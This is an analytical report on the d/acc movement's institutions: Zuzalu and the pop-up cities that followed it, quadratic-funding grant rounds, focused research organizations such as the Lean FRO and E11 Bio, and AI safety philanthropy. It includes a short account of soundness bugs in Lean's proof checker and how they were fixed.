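Buterin (2023), in *Why I Built Zuzalu*, explains that he wanted something between a hacker house, which can last for years but usually holds only ten or twenty people, and a conference, which attracts thousands for a week. In January 2023 a team of four began looking for a site and chose a resort in Montenegro. They got a much lower price than usual by renting a hundred apartments at once, out of season. They asked about a dozen people to invite others, and sent an application form to Ethereum developers, longevity researchers and European rationalists, a community that discusses reasoning and often the risks of AI. About 200 residents stayed from 25 March to 25 May, and others visited for shorter periods.

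Buterin paid part of the cost, and subsidies helped people with little money attend. The total cost does not seem to be public. The organizers tried to keep shared meals to $15 per person per day. At that price, meals alone would come to about $180,000 for 200 people over two months.

Any resident could book the meeting room and hold an event. Talks covered zero-knowledge proofs, longevity, synthetic biology, AI, public goods and "network states" (online communities that aim to acquire territory). Someone also charted when people expected powerful AI to arrive, and Buterin later reproduced the chart in *d/acc* to show how widely they disagreed. It appears beside the objection that defences may come too late.

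Little suggests that d/acc itself came out of Zuzalu. When Buterin wrote about the gathering in October 2023, the month before his d/acc essay, he did not mention defensive technology, which Balvi was already funding. At Zuzalu he was mainly testing whether an online community could live together and improve new tools by using them every day.

### From Istanbul to Goa

ZuConnect brought roughly 300 full-time residents to Istanbul for two weeks in autumn 2023. According to Gitcoin's *Zuzalu and Pop-Up Cities* (2026), Buterin then recommended that attendees organize their own gatherings. About 20 groups did so within 18 months of the original event.

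Vitalia, on the Honduran island of Roatán, focused on longevity companies and later split into two groups. ZuVillage Georgia planned for 300 to 500 people and named d/acc as its inspiration. In November 2024, eight pop-ups ran in Chiang Mai at about the same time, according to the slides for *Town Hall + ETH 10yr anniversary* (2025), a meeting of Zuzalu's organizers and followers. Buterin writes in *Let a thousand societies bloom* (2025) that this arrangement is the most sustainable he has found. Each organizer has to attract only 30 to 300 people, but residents can also meet people from the other pop-ups.

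Edge City has lasted longer than most pop-up cities. Two of its four founders helped organize Zuzalu, and the other two joined them for ZuConnect. The founders early on described Edge City on Gitcoin as a "society incubator", a place to try out new technologies, customs and organizations.

Much of the work at an Edge City village happens in residencies. For its 2024 village in Chiang Mai, Edge City planned five groups of 20 to 40 people, each studying one subject for a month. Each group's leader designed its programme and could invite members, but had to open part of the programme to the rest of the village. By 2026 the format was looser. The guide to Edge City India describes residencies of 5 to 50 people, who usually share a villa or small hotel for some or all of three weeks. Some groups try to finish a product, and others think through a problem.

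The table compares the length of several gatherings, using organizers' plans where no later account gives the dates.

| Gathering | Date | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Zuzalu, Montenegro | March–May 2023 | Two months |
| ZuConnect, Istanbul | October–November 2023 | Two weeks |
| ZuBerlin | May–June 2024 | Two weeks |
| Edge Esmeralda, California | June 2024 | One month |
| Edge City Lanna, Chiang Mai | Autumn 2024 | One month |
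| Edge Esmeralda, California | Spring 2025 | Four weeks |
| ZuBerlin | June 2025 | Ten days |
| Edge City, Patagonia | October–November 2025 | Four weeks |
| Edge City India, Goa | October–November 2026 | Three weeks |

### How quadratic funding divided 500 ether

In January 2024, Gitcoin's *Announcing* (2024) invited applications for two rounds of grants. Each round had 166.5 ether for new gatherings and 83.5 ether for open software that would help the movement. A team needed at least one core member who had spent more than a week at a Zuzalu event. The announcement did not call for defensive technology.

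The organizers divided the money by quadratic funding, which tops up small gifts from a central pool. If donors give a project the amounts c₁, c₂, … cₙ, its weight is

w = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)² − (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ).

Each project's share of the pool is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Suppose three projects each raise $100 and compete for a pool of $1,020.

| Gifts | Weight | Share of the pool |
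|---|---|---|
| 100 gifts of $1 | 100² − 100 = 9,900 | $990 |
| 4 gifts of $25 | 20² − 100 = 300 | $30 |
| 1 gift of $100 | 10² − 100 = 0 | $0 |

Donors tend to give too little to a public good because they ignore everyone else's benefit from it, and the square roots correct for this. If the pool is large enough to pay every weight in full, a project's total funding, including gifts, is F = (√c₁ + … + √cₙ)². If donor i gives one more dollar, F rises by (√c₁ + … + √cₙ)/√cᵢ dollars. A self-interested donor stops giving when the benefit from that increase falls to $1. At that point, one more dollar of funding is worth √cᵢ/(√c₁ + … + √cₙ) to donor i. These fractions add up to 1, so an extra dollar for the project is worth one dollar to the donors combined, which is when the project has the right amount of money.

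A real pool is too small for this, so organizers scale the payments down. The scaled payments are no longer exactly right, but they still reward broad support. The method also depends on each account belonging to a different person. Somebody who splits $100 among 100 accounts raises a project's weight from zero to 9,900. Lee (2024), who had managed an earlier Zuzalu round, reports in *Retrospective of the Zuzalu Gitcoin Rounds and Suggestions* that screening out such fake donors was a significant problem. Lee suggested checking names through credit card payments, which would also make it easier for people without cryptocurrency to give.

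The first round ran from 30 January to 23 February 2024. Gitcoin's *Zuzalu Q1-Events Round* confirms the pool of 166.5 ether, then worth $418,213, and lists 41 projects and 4,068 donors, with an average donation of about $5. Gitcoin's *Zuzalu Q1-Tech Round* confirms the 83.5 ether, then worth $209,735, and lists 33 projects and 4,686 donors, with an average donation of about $2.

The slides for *Town Hall + ETH 10yr anniversary* and Bankless' *The Legacy of Zuzalu* both give lower numbers of funded projects, 32 for events and 28 for technology. Some listed projects probably received nothing from the pool. Gitcoin's list of events includes two projects that were not events, a seller of private internet connections and a marketplace for recipes.

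| Round in 2024 | Pool | Projects funded | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, events | 166.5 ether | 32 | 5.2 ether, or about $13,100 |
| First, technology | 83.5 ether | 28 | 3.0 ether, or about $7,500 |
| Second, events | 166.5 ether | 14 | 11.9 ether |
| Second, technology | 83.5 ether | 29 | 2.9 ether |

Across both rounds, 500 ether paid for 103 grants, an average of 4.9 ether each, or about $12,200 at the ether price in Gitcoin's records of the first round.

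The typical event may have received much less than the average. Bankless reports that Edge Esmeralda got $217,000 from the first round. If all of that came from the pool, the other 31 events averaged about $6,500. But Gitcoin's records show that no project reached the limit of 83.25 ether per project, worth about $209,000 at the same price. Bankless may have included direct gifts or used a later price for ether.

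For the second round, in July and August 2024, the organizers changed who could donate. Under Gitcoin's instructions, only people who had attended Zuzalu or lived at ZuConnect could give, up to a total of 0.1 ether each. This made fake accounts much less useful. It also left the decision to a small group, since the two gatherings had only about 500 full-time residents in total and some people had attended both. The rule suits the funding of gatherings, because past residents know which organizers they would trust, but it would work badly for clean air or outbreak detection, where most of the people who benefit would have no vote.

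### d/acc Discovery Day and the Shift Grants

Few of the projects in the first Zuzalu round mentioned d/acc. The movement's first significant event was Discovery Day, held in November 2024 at Devcon, Ethereum's developer conference. Talks covered biological defence, crypto security, neurotechnology, decentralized AI, physical resilience and "public epistemics", the study of how a society works out what is true. The day ended with a half-hour discussion, *d/acc closing panel* (Buterin, Hanson and Dourado, 2024).

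Smaller efforts followed. Slides from a March 2025 town hall advertised a d/acc day at the University of California, Berkeley. Another group planned a pop-up in Recife, Brazil, for that October and hoped to use the city's "regulatory sandbox", which lets companies test products under special rules. A few months before the planned opening, city officials were concerned about the timing.

The themes for Edge Esmeralda in June 2025 were broader. Edge Esmeralda (2025) lists "Reality Reinvented", "Environments of Tomorrow" and "Emergent Futures" for the second, third and fourth weeks, with sessions on robots, urban design and neurotechnology. Some smaller groups evidently had d/acc as a theme, since the guide to Edge City India mentions d/acc and cybersecurity among past residencies. The guide says residencies in general have led to open-source tools, research collaborations and companies, but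 it gives no examples.

A separate programme, Shift Grants, specifically funds d/acc work. OSV (2025), which runs fellowships for researchers and creative workers, advertised it in August 2025 alongside an Edge City fellowship. Small grants were $5,000 to $15,000 and larger ones $20,000 to $40,000, with applications accepted at any time. Even the maximum is slightly below the $44,000 average of Foresight's first ten AI safety grants. OSV did not say who ran or financed the programme. No list of recipients seems to be public, so it is impossible to tell what the grants have achieved.

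Shift Grants are easy to confuse with the Inflection Grants described in Edge Esmeralda's *Announcing Our First Inflection Grantees*. The Inflection programme, supported by the investor Long Journey Ventures, did not require recipients to work on defence. It gave $2,000 each to five young people working on health, climate, biotechnology and materials.

### What began at the gatherings

Gitcoin credits Zuzalu and its successors with producing hundreds of projects, companies and ideas in their first year, but names only a few. Four can be traced from a gathering to some kind of result.

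The best documented of these projects is Zupass, an identity system that the research group 0xPARC built for Zuzalu. It uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let residents prove that they lived there without revealing which resident they were, for example to vote in an anonymous poll. Buterin recalls that it started as clunky hackathon software and became easier to use than many older blockchain applications because residents kept reporting problems. Zupass also handled tickets and access to private chats at ZuConnect, and checked who could donate in the second grant round. Gitcoin reports that communities outside the Zuzalu network have adopted it.

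Zuzalu probably helped 0xPARC improve Zupass faster, because 200 people there needed the software every day for two months. 0xPARC would have struggled to find such users elsewhere, though it might well have built Zupass anyway, since it already had the cryptographers and its foundation paid three full-time developers. Cursive, an app that finds interests two people share without disclosing the rest, had a similar trial at the gathering in Chiang Mai. Both apps protect privacy, so they arguably count as defensive technology.

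Developers at Zuzalu built Daimo, an app that lets friends split a bill in the stablecoin USDC, after noticing that residents hardly used cryptocurrency for everyday purchases. However, cryptocurrency users had wanted convenient payments for years, so a similar app would probably have appeared without Zuzalu. Daimo also has no particular use against an attack or an epidemic.

The pop-ups in Chiang Mai show how one gathering can lead to others. In the first grant round, Gitcoin listed a proposal to pay a coordinator who would introduce groups to venues there, and eight pop-ups took place that November. The coordinator may have made this possible, but the list does not show that the proposal received money from the pool. Edge City was already planning a gathering in Southeast Asia before Devcon, so at least one of the eight might have come without the coordinator's help.

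Edge City itself is the project most clearly attributable to Zuzalu, and it would almost certainly not exist in its present form without it. Its founders worked together at the earlier gatherings, and it was still organizing villages more than three years after Zuzalu. In December 2025 Buterin had heard that it was bringing in more cash than it spent. This is second-hand, and the Ethereum Foundation (2025) had given Edge City a grant for that year's villages, so it is unclear whether ticket sales alone would cover the costs. But Edge City mainly organizes more gatherings, and its existence does not show that they help people build defences.

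Selection makes the other successes harder to interpret. Someone willing to spend two months with cryptographers and biologists was probably already likely to start a project. A fair test would compare residents with similar applicants who just missed a place, and would count the residents' time. Two months for 200 people is about 33 person-years, although many residents presumably kept doing their usual jobs.

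### Whether d/acc joined separate fields

In *d/acc*, Buterin writes that at Discovery Day, unlike at most conferences with a varied programme, "it felt like people actually enjoyed learning about very different kinds of work". He adds that people who had spent years on these technologies were becoming more aware of one another.

Pop-up cities and conferences can introduce researchers to useful work in other fields. Biologists who need health data from many people, for example, may not know that cryptographers can keep it private, and even a short meeting could save them years.

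Still, Buterin was judging the mood at an event about his own idea, and interest on the day is weaker evidence than a joint project a year later. Most of the documented results, including Zupass, Daimo and Cursive, grew out of cryptography or cryptocurrency. At the same Devcon, Edge City's organizers and others ran a workshop called *Building Pop-up Villages that Accelerate Real World Crypto Adoption* (Kosters, Sun and colleagues, 2024), which suggests they were also pursuing the narrower goal of crypto adoption. Gitcoin says the mix of people at Zuzalu led to collaborations that a single-subject conference would not have produced, but gives no example.

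Buterin has acknowledged that Ethereum dominated Zuzalu, but argues that a gathering doesn't have to represent every field equally as long as it connects groups that would otherwise take no interest in each other. This is reasonable, but it depends on those connections forming, which makes the missing examples more important.

### Cost, selection and short attention

Buterin also criticizes the cost of pop-up cities. In *Let a thousand societies bloom* he complains that short rentals cost more than long ones, that organizers negotiating in a new place are easy to overcharge, and that "Edge City is not cheap to attend". Residency members in Chiang Mai had to buy tickets to the village like everyone else.

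Organizers have offered some people free places. For the Patagonia village, OSV advertised a fully paid residency for six builders aged 25 or under. Buterin's broader answer is permanent sites, where organizers can negotiate long leases and reuse what they buy. One example is Frontier Tower, a 16-storey building in San Francisco, which in early 2025 advertised membership for $120 to $190 a month.

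Money was not the only barrier. Buterin observed that Zuzalu's residents were mostly young, that about a third were already digital nomads, and that the few families with children stayed only a few days. Subsidies brought in people who were not rich, but he conceded that they were "still quite elite in terms of their social connections". The dozen original inviters presumably chose people they knew or admired. Later gatherings took applications more widely, though residency leaders could still choose many of their own members.

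This selection matters more for some defences than for others. A cryptographer can write and test a privacy tool at a pop-up city, but work on clean indoor air also needs building engineers, school managers and safety regulators, who are much less likely to be free for a month. Local people could supply some of that experience, but Buterin has found it hard to involve them more than superficially. He recommends returning to the same place for years, as Edge Esmeralda has done in Healdsburg, California. NS Nodes' *Nodes Digest #16* reports that the 2026 village there included a month-long project to help restaurants, wineries and shops use AI.

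The gatherings have tended to get shorter. ZuBerlin went from two weeks to ten days in a year. Edge City had planned six to eight weeks in Southeast Asia in 2024, but its residencies there lasted a month, and the India village was planned for three weeks. A shorter stay is easier for people with jobs and children, but it loses part of what made Zuzalu different. Buterin thinks people treat a week as a break from their lives and two months as part of them, and he worries that pop-ups will end up as ordinary conferences. Lee proposed that the grant rounds fund only events of at least two weeks, with shared housing and 50 to 300 residents.

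Permanent sites would let a group keep working after the visitors leave, although Buterin fears they could turn into ordinary shared offices. Even with a permanent site, a safety trial for far-UVC lamps or a new security chip would take years, and a Shift Grant of at most $40,000 would cover only the beginning. People who meet at a pop-up city and start such a project still have to persuade a larger funder or an investor to pay for most of it.

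## Focused research organizations

A grant of $40,000 or $100,000 can start but not finish a project that needs twenty engineers for five years. A focused research organization (FRO) is a non-profit team with a large enough budget to finish such a project. Rodriques and Marblestone proposed in *Focused Research Organizations to Accelerate Science, Technology, and Medicine* (2020) that the next US administration create FROs. Each would be independent of universities, work on a single scientific or technical problem, and organize itself like a startup.

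The idea came from brain research. Adam Marblestone told MIT that he, Sam Rodriques, Andrew Payne and others had tried to start several large brain-mapping projects. Their experience convinced them that medium-sized engineering teams with a non-profit purpose had nowhere to go for support.

### The gap between laboratories and startups

The Entrepreneurs Network's *A New Model for Science* (2022) describes a focused research organization (FRO) project as too big for one academic laboratory, too complex for a loose collaboration between several, and not profitable enough for a startup. A university laboratory consists mostly of students and junior researchers who need papers of their own and leave after a few years. According to Convergent Research's *Get involved*, government programmes modelled on DARPA, the US defence research agency, usually divide a project among teams at existing institutions,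 whereas an FRO puts everyone in one new organization.

Adam Marblestone and Anastasia Gamick founded Convergent Research in 2021 to set up focused research organizations. It has launched almost a dozen and reports almost $400 million in funding from more than 30 individuals and institutions. Marblestone will move from chief executive to adviser on 1 December 2026.

### The life of an FRO

Convergent first looks for a missing tool or dataset that holds back a whole field. Marblestone and Gamick found in *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward* that scientists rarely work out such ideas without a real chance of funding. Convergent therefore interviews researchers, commissions studies of particular fields and holds open calls. It then discards ideas that a laboratory, company or government institute could carry out. Marblestone and Gamick guess that 100 to 200 suitable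 gaps remain.

FRO founders often come from universities or large companies. Many have never managed a fast-growing staff or had to release something before it felt perfect, so Convergent now recommends executive coaches and early hires with industry experience. Recruiting was easier than sceptics expected, although large technology companies still outbid FROs for some specialists.

Convergent planned for each of its first FROs to have 10 to 30 full-time staff and spend $20 million to $50 million over three to seven years. A team of 20 that spends $35 million in five years costs $350,000 per person per year, including equipment. At $20 million to $50 million per FRO, filling all the gaps Marblestone and Gamick expect would cost $2 billion to $10 billion.

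Setting milestones caused more trouble than recruiting. Convergent had copied DARPA's practice of writing numerical goals into contracts years ahead, but the right goals changed as teams learned from failed experiments. FROs now keep a fixed long-term aim and revise their near-term goals several times a year. They also set "go/no-go" points, when a team checks whether the project's premise still holds and may stop early. Convergent sits on the FROs' boards and deals with their donors. It tries to raise most of the budget at the start, because a fast-moving team has trouble finding more money halfway through.

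Each FRO has to get its results to users, some by publishing data or software and others by working through an established institution. Convergent asks founders to plan early for where the work will go when the term ends: a permanent foundation (nicknamed ".org"), a state-supported service (".gov") or a company (".com"). Marblestone and Gamick wrote in autumn 2025 that the first wave of these transitions was under way. They name no FRO that Convergent stopped early, so there is little evidence yet of how strictly teams apply the go/no-go points.

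### The Lean FRO and machine-checked proofs

Lean is a programming language and a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Leonardo de Moura created it at Microsoft in 2013. In July 2023 he and Sebastian Ullrich founded the Lean FRO under Convergent, with a plan to make the language self-sustaining within five years (Lean FRO, 2023). The organization's first donors were the Simons Foundation International, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Richard Merkin.

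A small part of Lean called the kernel checks each step of a proof. It applies the same rules whether a person or an AI model wrote the proof, so nobody has to trust the author. Engineers can use this to verify software. They state a requirement in Lean, for example that a program never shows a file to someone without permission. They write the program in Lean or translate it into Lean, then prove that it meets the requirement for every possible input.

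A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible pairs of inputs, or about 3.4 × 10^38, so a computer testing a billion pairs a second would need about 10^22 years to check them all. A proof covers every pair at once, but only for the property that the engineers stated, and it doesn't reveal whether they forgot to state another.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, uses Lean for Cedar, a language in which its customers write rules about who may do what. According to Lean FRO, AWS engineers built a working model of Cedar in Lean, proved security properties of the model, and then checked that the model and the real code gave the same answers to the same inputs. The proofs cover the model rather than the code that customers run, so AWS relies on testing to link the two. Aeneas, a tool that translates programs written in Rust into Lean, narrows this gap. Lean FRO says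 Microsoft Research reported in July 2026 that it had used Aeneas to verify algorithms in SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library.

The most ambitious security project is Signal Shot, which Signal, the Lean FRO and the Beneficial AI Foundation, led by the physicist Max Tegmark, announced in April 2026. They want to verify Signal's message encryption protocol and the Rust code that implements it. Signal secures messages for more than 100 million people, according to de Moura (2026) in *Lean*. Under the Beneficial AI Foundation's plan, one team proves security properties of the protocol against a model of an attacker, while another translates and verifies individual functions. A later stage connects the two.

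AI has made this kind of verification much faster. Slides by Lean FRO (2026) report that verifying a safety check in Move, a programming language for blockchains, took 27 working days with AI help. People who had just finished the work estimated that it would have taken five to six months without AI, but they had never tried it that way.

### When Lean accepted false proofs

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about whole numbers. The "disproof" exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. Lean FRO's *The Lean Language Reference* (2026) acknowledges that a malicious program could make the kernel accept a proof of False, a statement that can never hold. Every statement follows from False, so the bug allowed a proof of anything.

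In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, forum user skybrian quotes the team's account of the repair. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short example and reported it on 28 July, and the team pushed a fix an hour later. An independently written checker called nanoda did not have the same bug, but Kumar showed that a single proof could pass both checkers by exploiting this bug and an unrelated one in nanoda.

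In September, the security firm Trail of Bits found a second fault, outside the kernel, while using an AI model to review code. The fault was in a function that extracts pieces of text. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reports that Lean 4.33.1 marked the firm's short, nonsensical proof of the theorem as checked. The Lean developers have since patched the fault.

Both faults matter more for security than for mathematics. A mathematician who sees a two-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem will know that something is wrong, but a company that receives a 100,000-line proof about its payment system may not. To address them, Lean FRO's plan for September 2026 to February 2027 includes commands that recheck a finished proof with several independent kernels, and it wants every user to run these commands routinely. It has also released an external checker whose consistency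 has been proven in Lean. That proof depends on Lean itself, so separately written checkers are still needed.

### How defensive Lean is

Verified software fits well in Buterin's category of cyber defence. A proof that a program lacks a certain flaw helps everyone who runs it and barely helps attackers. Lean also supports privacy. AWS uses SampCert, a Lean library, to prove that a product adds noise correctly for differential privacy.

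However, most of Lean's recent successes are in mathematics. Lean FRO's list for 2026 includes a formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem by the AI company Anthropic, new results on prime numbers, and solutions to several problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The FRO's own three AI projects are a library of AI-written mathematics, verified software for algebra, and a registry of checked results. Marblestone and Gamick chose Lean because mathematicians needed to trust one another's proofs, and its usefulness for security became clearer later.

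Lean also speeds up AI development. An AI model can attempt a proof, learn from Lean whether it succeeded, and try again without waiting for a person. In Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language to bring mathematical guarantees*, Byron Cook and Shawn Bice of AWS say that AI developers have made such proofs a key method for training models that make fewer errors. Models that reason better may also be better at carrying out attacks. The FRO seems a good investment for a d/acc donor who values secure software, but only a minority of its work is plainly defensive.

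The FRO deserves only some of the credit for Lean. The language was ten years old when the FRO began, volunteers had started Lean's main library, Mathlib, in 2017, and AI companies would probably have used Lean without the FRO. The FRO's clearest contributions are maintenance and features that volunteers had little time for, such as a new compiler and a tool called grind that completes routine steps of proofs.

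### E11 Bio and the wiring of the brain

E11 Bio, which Convergent set up in Alameda, California, in 2021, wants to make it cheap to map a connectome, the complete wiring of a brain. With current methods, researchers slice the tissue very thinly, photograph each slice with an electron microscope, and use AI to trace every nerve cell through the images. People then correct the AI's many mistakes by hand. *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) estimates that these corrections make up more than 95 percent of the cost. For one mouse brain, they would cost $7 billion to $21 billion.

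E11's method, PRISM, makes neighbouring cells look different. Researchers inject a mouse's brain with a mixture of viruses, each of which makes a cell produce one of 18 marker proteins. Each cell receives a random subset of the viruses, so most cells produce a combination of three to six proteins, which serves as a barcode. They embed the tissue in a gel and swell it to five times its length so that an ordinary light microscope can show fine detail. They then stain and photograph the proteins a few at a time. Software uses the barcodes to separate cells that touch and to rejoin pieces of the same cell.

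In *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing*, Payne, Sheridan and colleagues (2025) report testing PRISM on part of a mouse's hippocampus. Barcodes let the software trace a cell about four times as far before its first error, and automatic rejoining increased this to eight times. The result applies only to cells the viruses had labelled.

Eighteen proteins allow 2^18 − 1 = 262,143 barcodes, but some combinations are much more common than others. Each protein appeared in about a fifth of the cells. If the proteins spread independently, the chance that two random cells carry the same barcode is

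(0.2² + 0.8²)^18 ≈ 0.001.

A one-in-a-thousand chance that two cells share a barcode is low enough for a small sample, and 80 percent of the cells in the pilot had a unique barcode. A whole mouse brain has tens of millions of nerve cells, so at the same rate each cell would share its barcode with tens of thousands of others on average. Using 36 proteins lowers the chance of a match to about one in a million. The software also compares only pieces that lie close together, so distant cells can safely share a barcode.

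The pilot covered 10 million cubic micrometres. A mouse brain is roughly 500 cubic millimetres, or 50,000 times as large. Payne planned to increase the volume about tenfold each year and to map a whole mouse brain within five years of December 2024. At that rate, reaching a whole brain would take 4.7 years, which leaves little room for delay. The preprint he had promised for early 2025 appeared that October, and E11 doesn't seem to have announced a larger volume since.

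He also aims to cut the total cost a hundredfold. If corrections make up 95 percent of the cost and become eight times cheaper, the total falls to 0.05 + 0.95/8, or about 17 percent of the original, a sixfold saving. Removing every correction would cut the total by a factor of 20. E11 would have to find the remaining factor of five in imaging and computing, where Payne expects savings of ten times or more.

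E11 Bio has published its data and some of its software under licences that allow commercial use. But according to *PRISM Technology*, it restricts the DNA for the barcodes to non-commercial users, so the method is less open than the "maximal viable open-source" that Buterin asks of his grantees.

E11 Bio's brain mapping is best described as basic neuroscience. The maps could help doctors treat disease, but their defensive value is speculative. Payne suggests that they could lead to safer AI based on the human brain, and E11 lists a 2025 article he wrote with Marblestone, *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, published by the Institute for Progress. The Foresight Institute, which funds brain emulation for a similar reason, has also given Payne a grant. But Payne's roadmap presents the same maps as blueprints for more capable AI that learns continually and uses less energy. A mouse connectome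 would arrive in late 2029 at the earliest, and researchers would then have to turn it into a safety method.

### FROs for biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI safety

Marblestone and Gamick report no existing Convergent projects in biosecurity, cybersecurity or AI safety. In 2022, The Entrepreneurs Network had named biosecurity as a field that needed new institutions. Three years later, Marblestone and Gamick were still "investigating" what FROs could do about biosecurity, cybersecurity and the control of AI systems.

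One AI safety team came close to becoming an FRO. Convergent and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), the British research funder, invited proposals in several areas, including mathematics for safe AI. They received nearly 100 applications and chose five founding teams for a six-month residency. One team worked on hardware-enabled governance, meaning chips or other equipment that let outsiders check or limit how people use AI. Convergent Research (2026) announced the two FROs that ARIA would launch: Meridial, which maps connections in living brains, and Echo Labs, which works on ecology. The hardware team was not one of them, though it may have found funding elsewhere.

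Its subject overlaps with that of Vensa, Buterin's effort on open chips, because outsiders can't rely on a chip's reports about AI use unless they can inspect the chip. Vensa resembles an FRO in that it works on one technical problem and plans to make its results open, but it has not published a budget or an end date.

Signal Shot is the closest to a cybersecurity FRO, although three existing organizations run it together. In biosecurity, germicidal ultraviolet would meet several of Convergent's criteria. Trials in real buildings are too large for most laboratories and too expensive for manufacturers, and they have a clear endpoint. An ordinary FRO budget would be two to five times the $9.4 million Balvi gave the University of Maryland for such work. The main doubt is whether a new organization could do more than a larger grant to researchers already in the field.

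### Who pays

Foundations and wealthy individuals funded the first FROs. Convergent Research's *E11 Bio* lists Eric and Wendy Schmidt, the Hearst Foundations, James Fickel and the Bechtel Foundation as E11's donors. The Lean FRO has increasingly drawn funding from companies that use its language. In July 2025 Alex Gerko, founder of the trading firm XTX Markets, gave $5 million each to the Lean FRO and Mathlib, according to Renaissance Philanthropy's *Lean FRO and Mathlib receive $10M from XTX Markets Founder Alex Gerko*.

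| Date | Recipient | Donor | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Lean FRO | Alex Gerko | $5 million |
| July 2025 | Mathlib | Alex Gerko | $5 million |
| February 2026 | Lean FRO | Harmonic, an AI company | $300,000 |
| April 2026 | Meridial and Echo Labs | ARIA | £21 million together |
| July 2026 | Lean FRO | Amazon | Not disclosed |
| September 2026 | Lean FRO | XTX Markets | Not disclosed |

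Harmonic said it donated $300,000 to the Lean FRO because its AI model uses Lean to check its answers (*Powering the Future of MSI with Inaugural $300,000 Donation to Lean FRO*). Amazon's gift was the largest the FRO had received, so it must have exceeded Gerko's $5 million. An even split of the ARIA funding reported in BriefGlance's *UK Unveils New Frontier for Science with ARIA-Backed Research Hubs* (2026) would give each team £10.5 million, well under Convergent's usual range.

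The US government may soon become a much larger funder of FROs. The Federation of American Scientists' *NSF Plans to Supercharge FRO-style Independent Labs* reports that the National Science Foundation plans to spend up to $1 billion on independent research organizations of this sort. The full amount would pay for 20 to 50 FROs at Convergent's usual budgets.

Donors from the d/acc movement are almost absent from the supporters of focused research organizations. Neither the Lean FRO nor E11 names Buterin, Balvi or Kanro among its supporters, although Convergent has other donors who might belong to the movement. The Ethereum Foundation supports ArkLib, a set of Lean libraries for checking the cryptographic proofs that blockchains use. In *Raising machine-checked security benchmarks to advance hash-based SNARKs through agentic collaboration* (2026), the foundation's formal verification team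 invites people to use AI agents to improve a security proof written in Lean. The foundation thus benefits from the Lean FRO's work, but there is no sign that it has donated to the organization.

The closest link between def/acc and FROs is Matt Clifford, who chaired ARIA when it backed its two FROs, neither of which is a defensive project. Cost is one reason the two movements aren't closer. The disclosed Balvi and Kanro grants total $85.2 million, which would have paid for only two to four FROs, and Buterin spread that money over about ten recipients.

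### The risk of choosing the wrong bottleneck

The $30 million that might pay for one FRO could instead fund 300 grants of $100,000. If the FRO has chosen the wrong problem, most of that money is lost. E11 faces this risk now because other groups are improving AI that traces cells in ordinary grey images. If they succeed, barcodes will save much less work.

E11's partial answer is its barcodes, which can reconnect a cell across a gap where a slice of tissue is missing. This is difficult for software that relies only on the cell's shape. Convergent's general answer is to revise goals often and to start some projects with just enough money to test the main assumption. The Lean FRO went further and replaced its yearly plans with six-month ones because AI is changing its field so fast. It also decided not to build a debugger, a tool for finding faults in programs, because AI agents are already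 good at that.

Frequent revision helps a team that has the right aim but the wrong method. If the aim is wrong, the team would have to recommend its own closure, which its staff and founders have a strong incentive to avoid. Convergent can use its board seats to insist on closure, but it also needs successes to show its donors. A donor could reduce this conflict of interest by paying an outside reviewer at each go/no-go point.

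### Upkeep after the term ends

The Lean FRO's five-year term ends in July 2028, but people who rely on verified software will still need someone to repair Lean's kernel. The July 2026 bug was fixed an hour after it was reported because paid staff were available. If the FRO had already closed, volunteers might have fixed it as quickly, but nobody would have been obliged to.

Permanent support is beginning to appear. Renaissance Philanthropy runs a Mathlib Initiative that pays for infrastructure and for editors who work alongside the volunteers, and Amazon describes its gift to the FRO as long-term. Amazon also argues that customers and regulators trust a proof more when an independent group maintains the tools, which gives it a reason to keep Lean outside the company. This arrangement carries a risk because Amazon is now the FRO's largest donor and employs its chief architect, de Moura. Having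 several donors of similar size would better protect the project if Amazon's interests changed.

Lean has rich users who can pay to maintain it. Neuroscience laboratories will find it harder to maintain E11's tools, and a system for detecting outbreaks might have only health agencies to fund its upkeep. Funders of a defensive FRO should therefore decide before the work begins who will pay for upkeep.

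### Tools that also help attackers

FROs try to build tools with as many uses as possible, and some of those uses may be harmful. Marblestone and Gamick point to cheap DNA sequencing, which lets scientists identify species from samples of air and water. The same technique helps detect new viruses, but it also helps anyone who wants to check a virus they have altered. The selection criteria Marblestone and Gamick describe do not include whether a tool would help defenders more than attackers.

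Defenders usually gain more from a tool that many people need for ordinary work and that attackers could manage without. Lean meets that test fairly well. A new method for designing viruses might not, and once an FRO has published it, nobody can withdraw it. Convergent could require a security review before release and allow teams to restrict sensitive parts to vetted users. The result would be less of a public good, but in biosecurity a funder may have good reason to accept that.

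## How the priorities compare with mainstream AI safety philanthropy

A defensive project that outgrows its first grant will often turn to the donors who fund most work on catastrophic AI risk. They have far more to give than d/acc's funders. At November's price, all of Buterin's ether was worth about $380 million, and Coefficient Giving expects to commit more than twice that to AI safety in 2026 alone. How much of this money could reach defensive technology depends on the donors' priorities.

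### The donors and their latest figures

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and field-building (training researchers and helping new organizations start). Coefficient Giving was on course to commit more than $1 billion to this work in 2026, including $352 million in August alone. Its biosecurity grants grew from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025, and had passed $150 million for 2026 by about September.

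The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organizes grants for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $34.3 million in recommended grants, well above the $10 million to $20 million SFF had planned. For 2026, SFF expects to distribute $20 million to $40 million.

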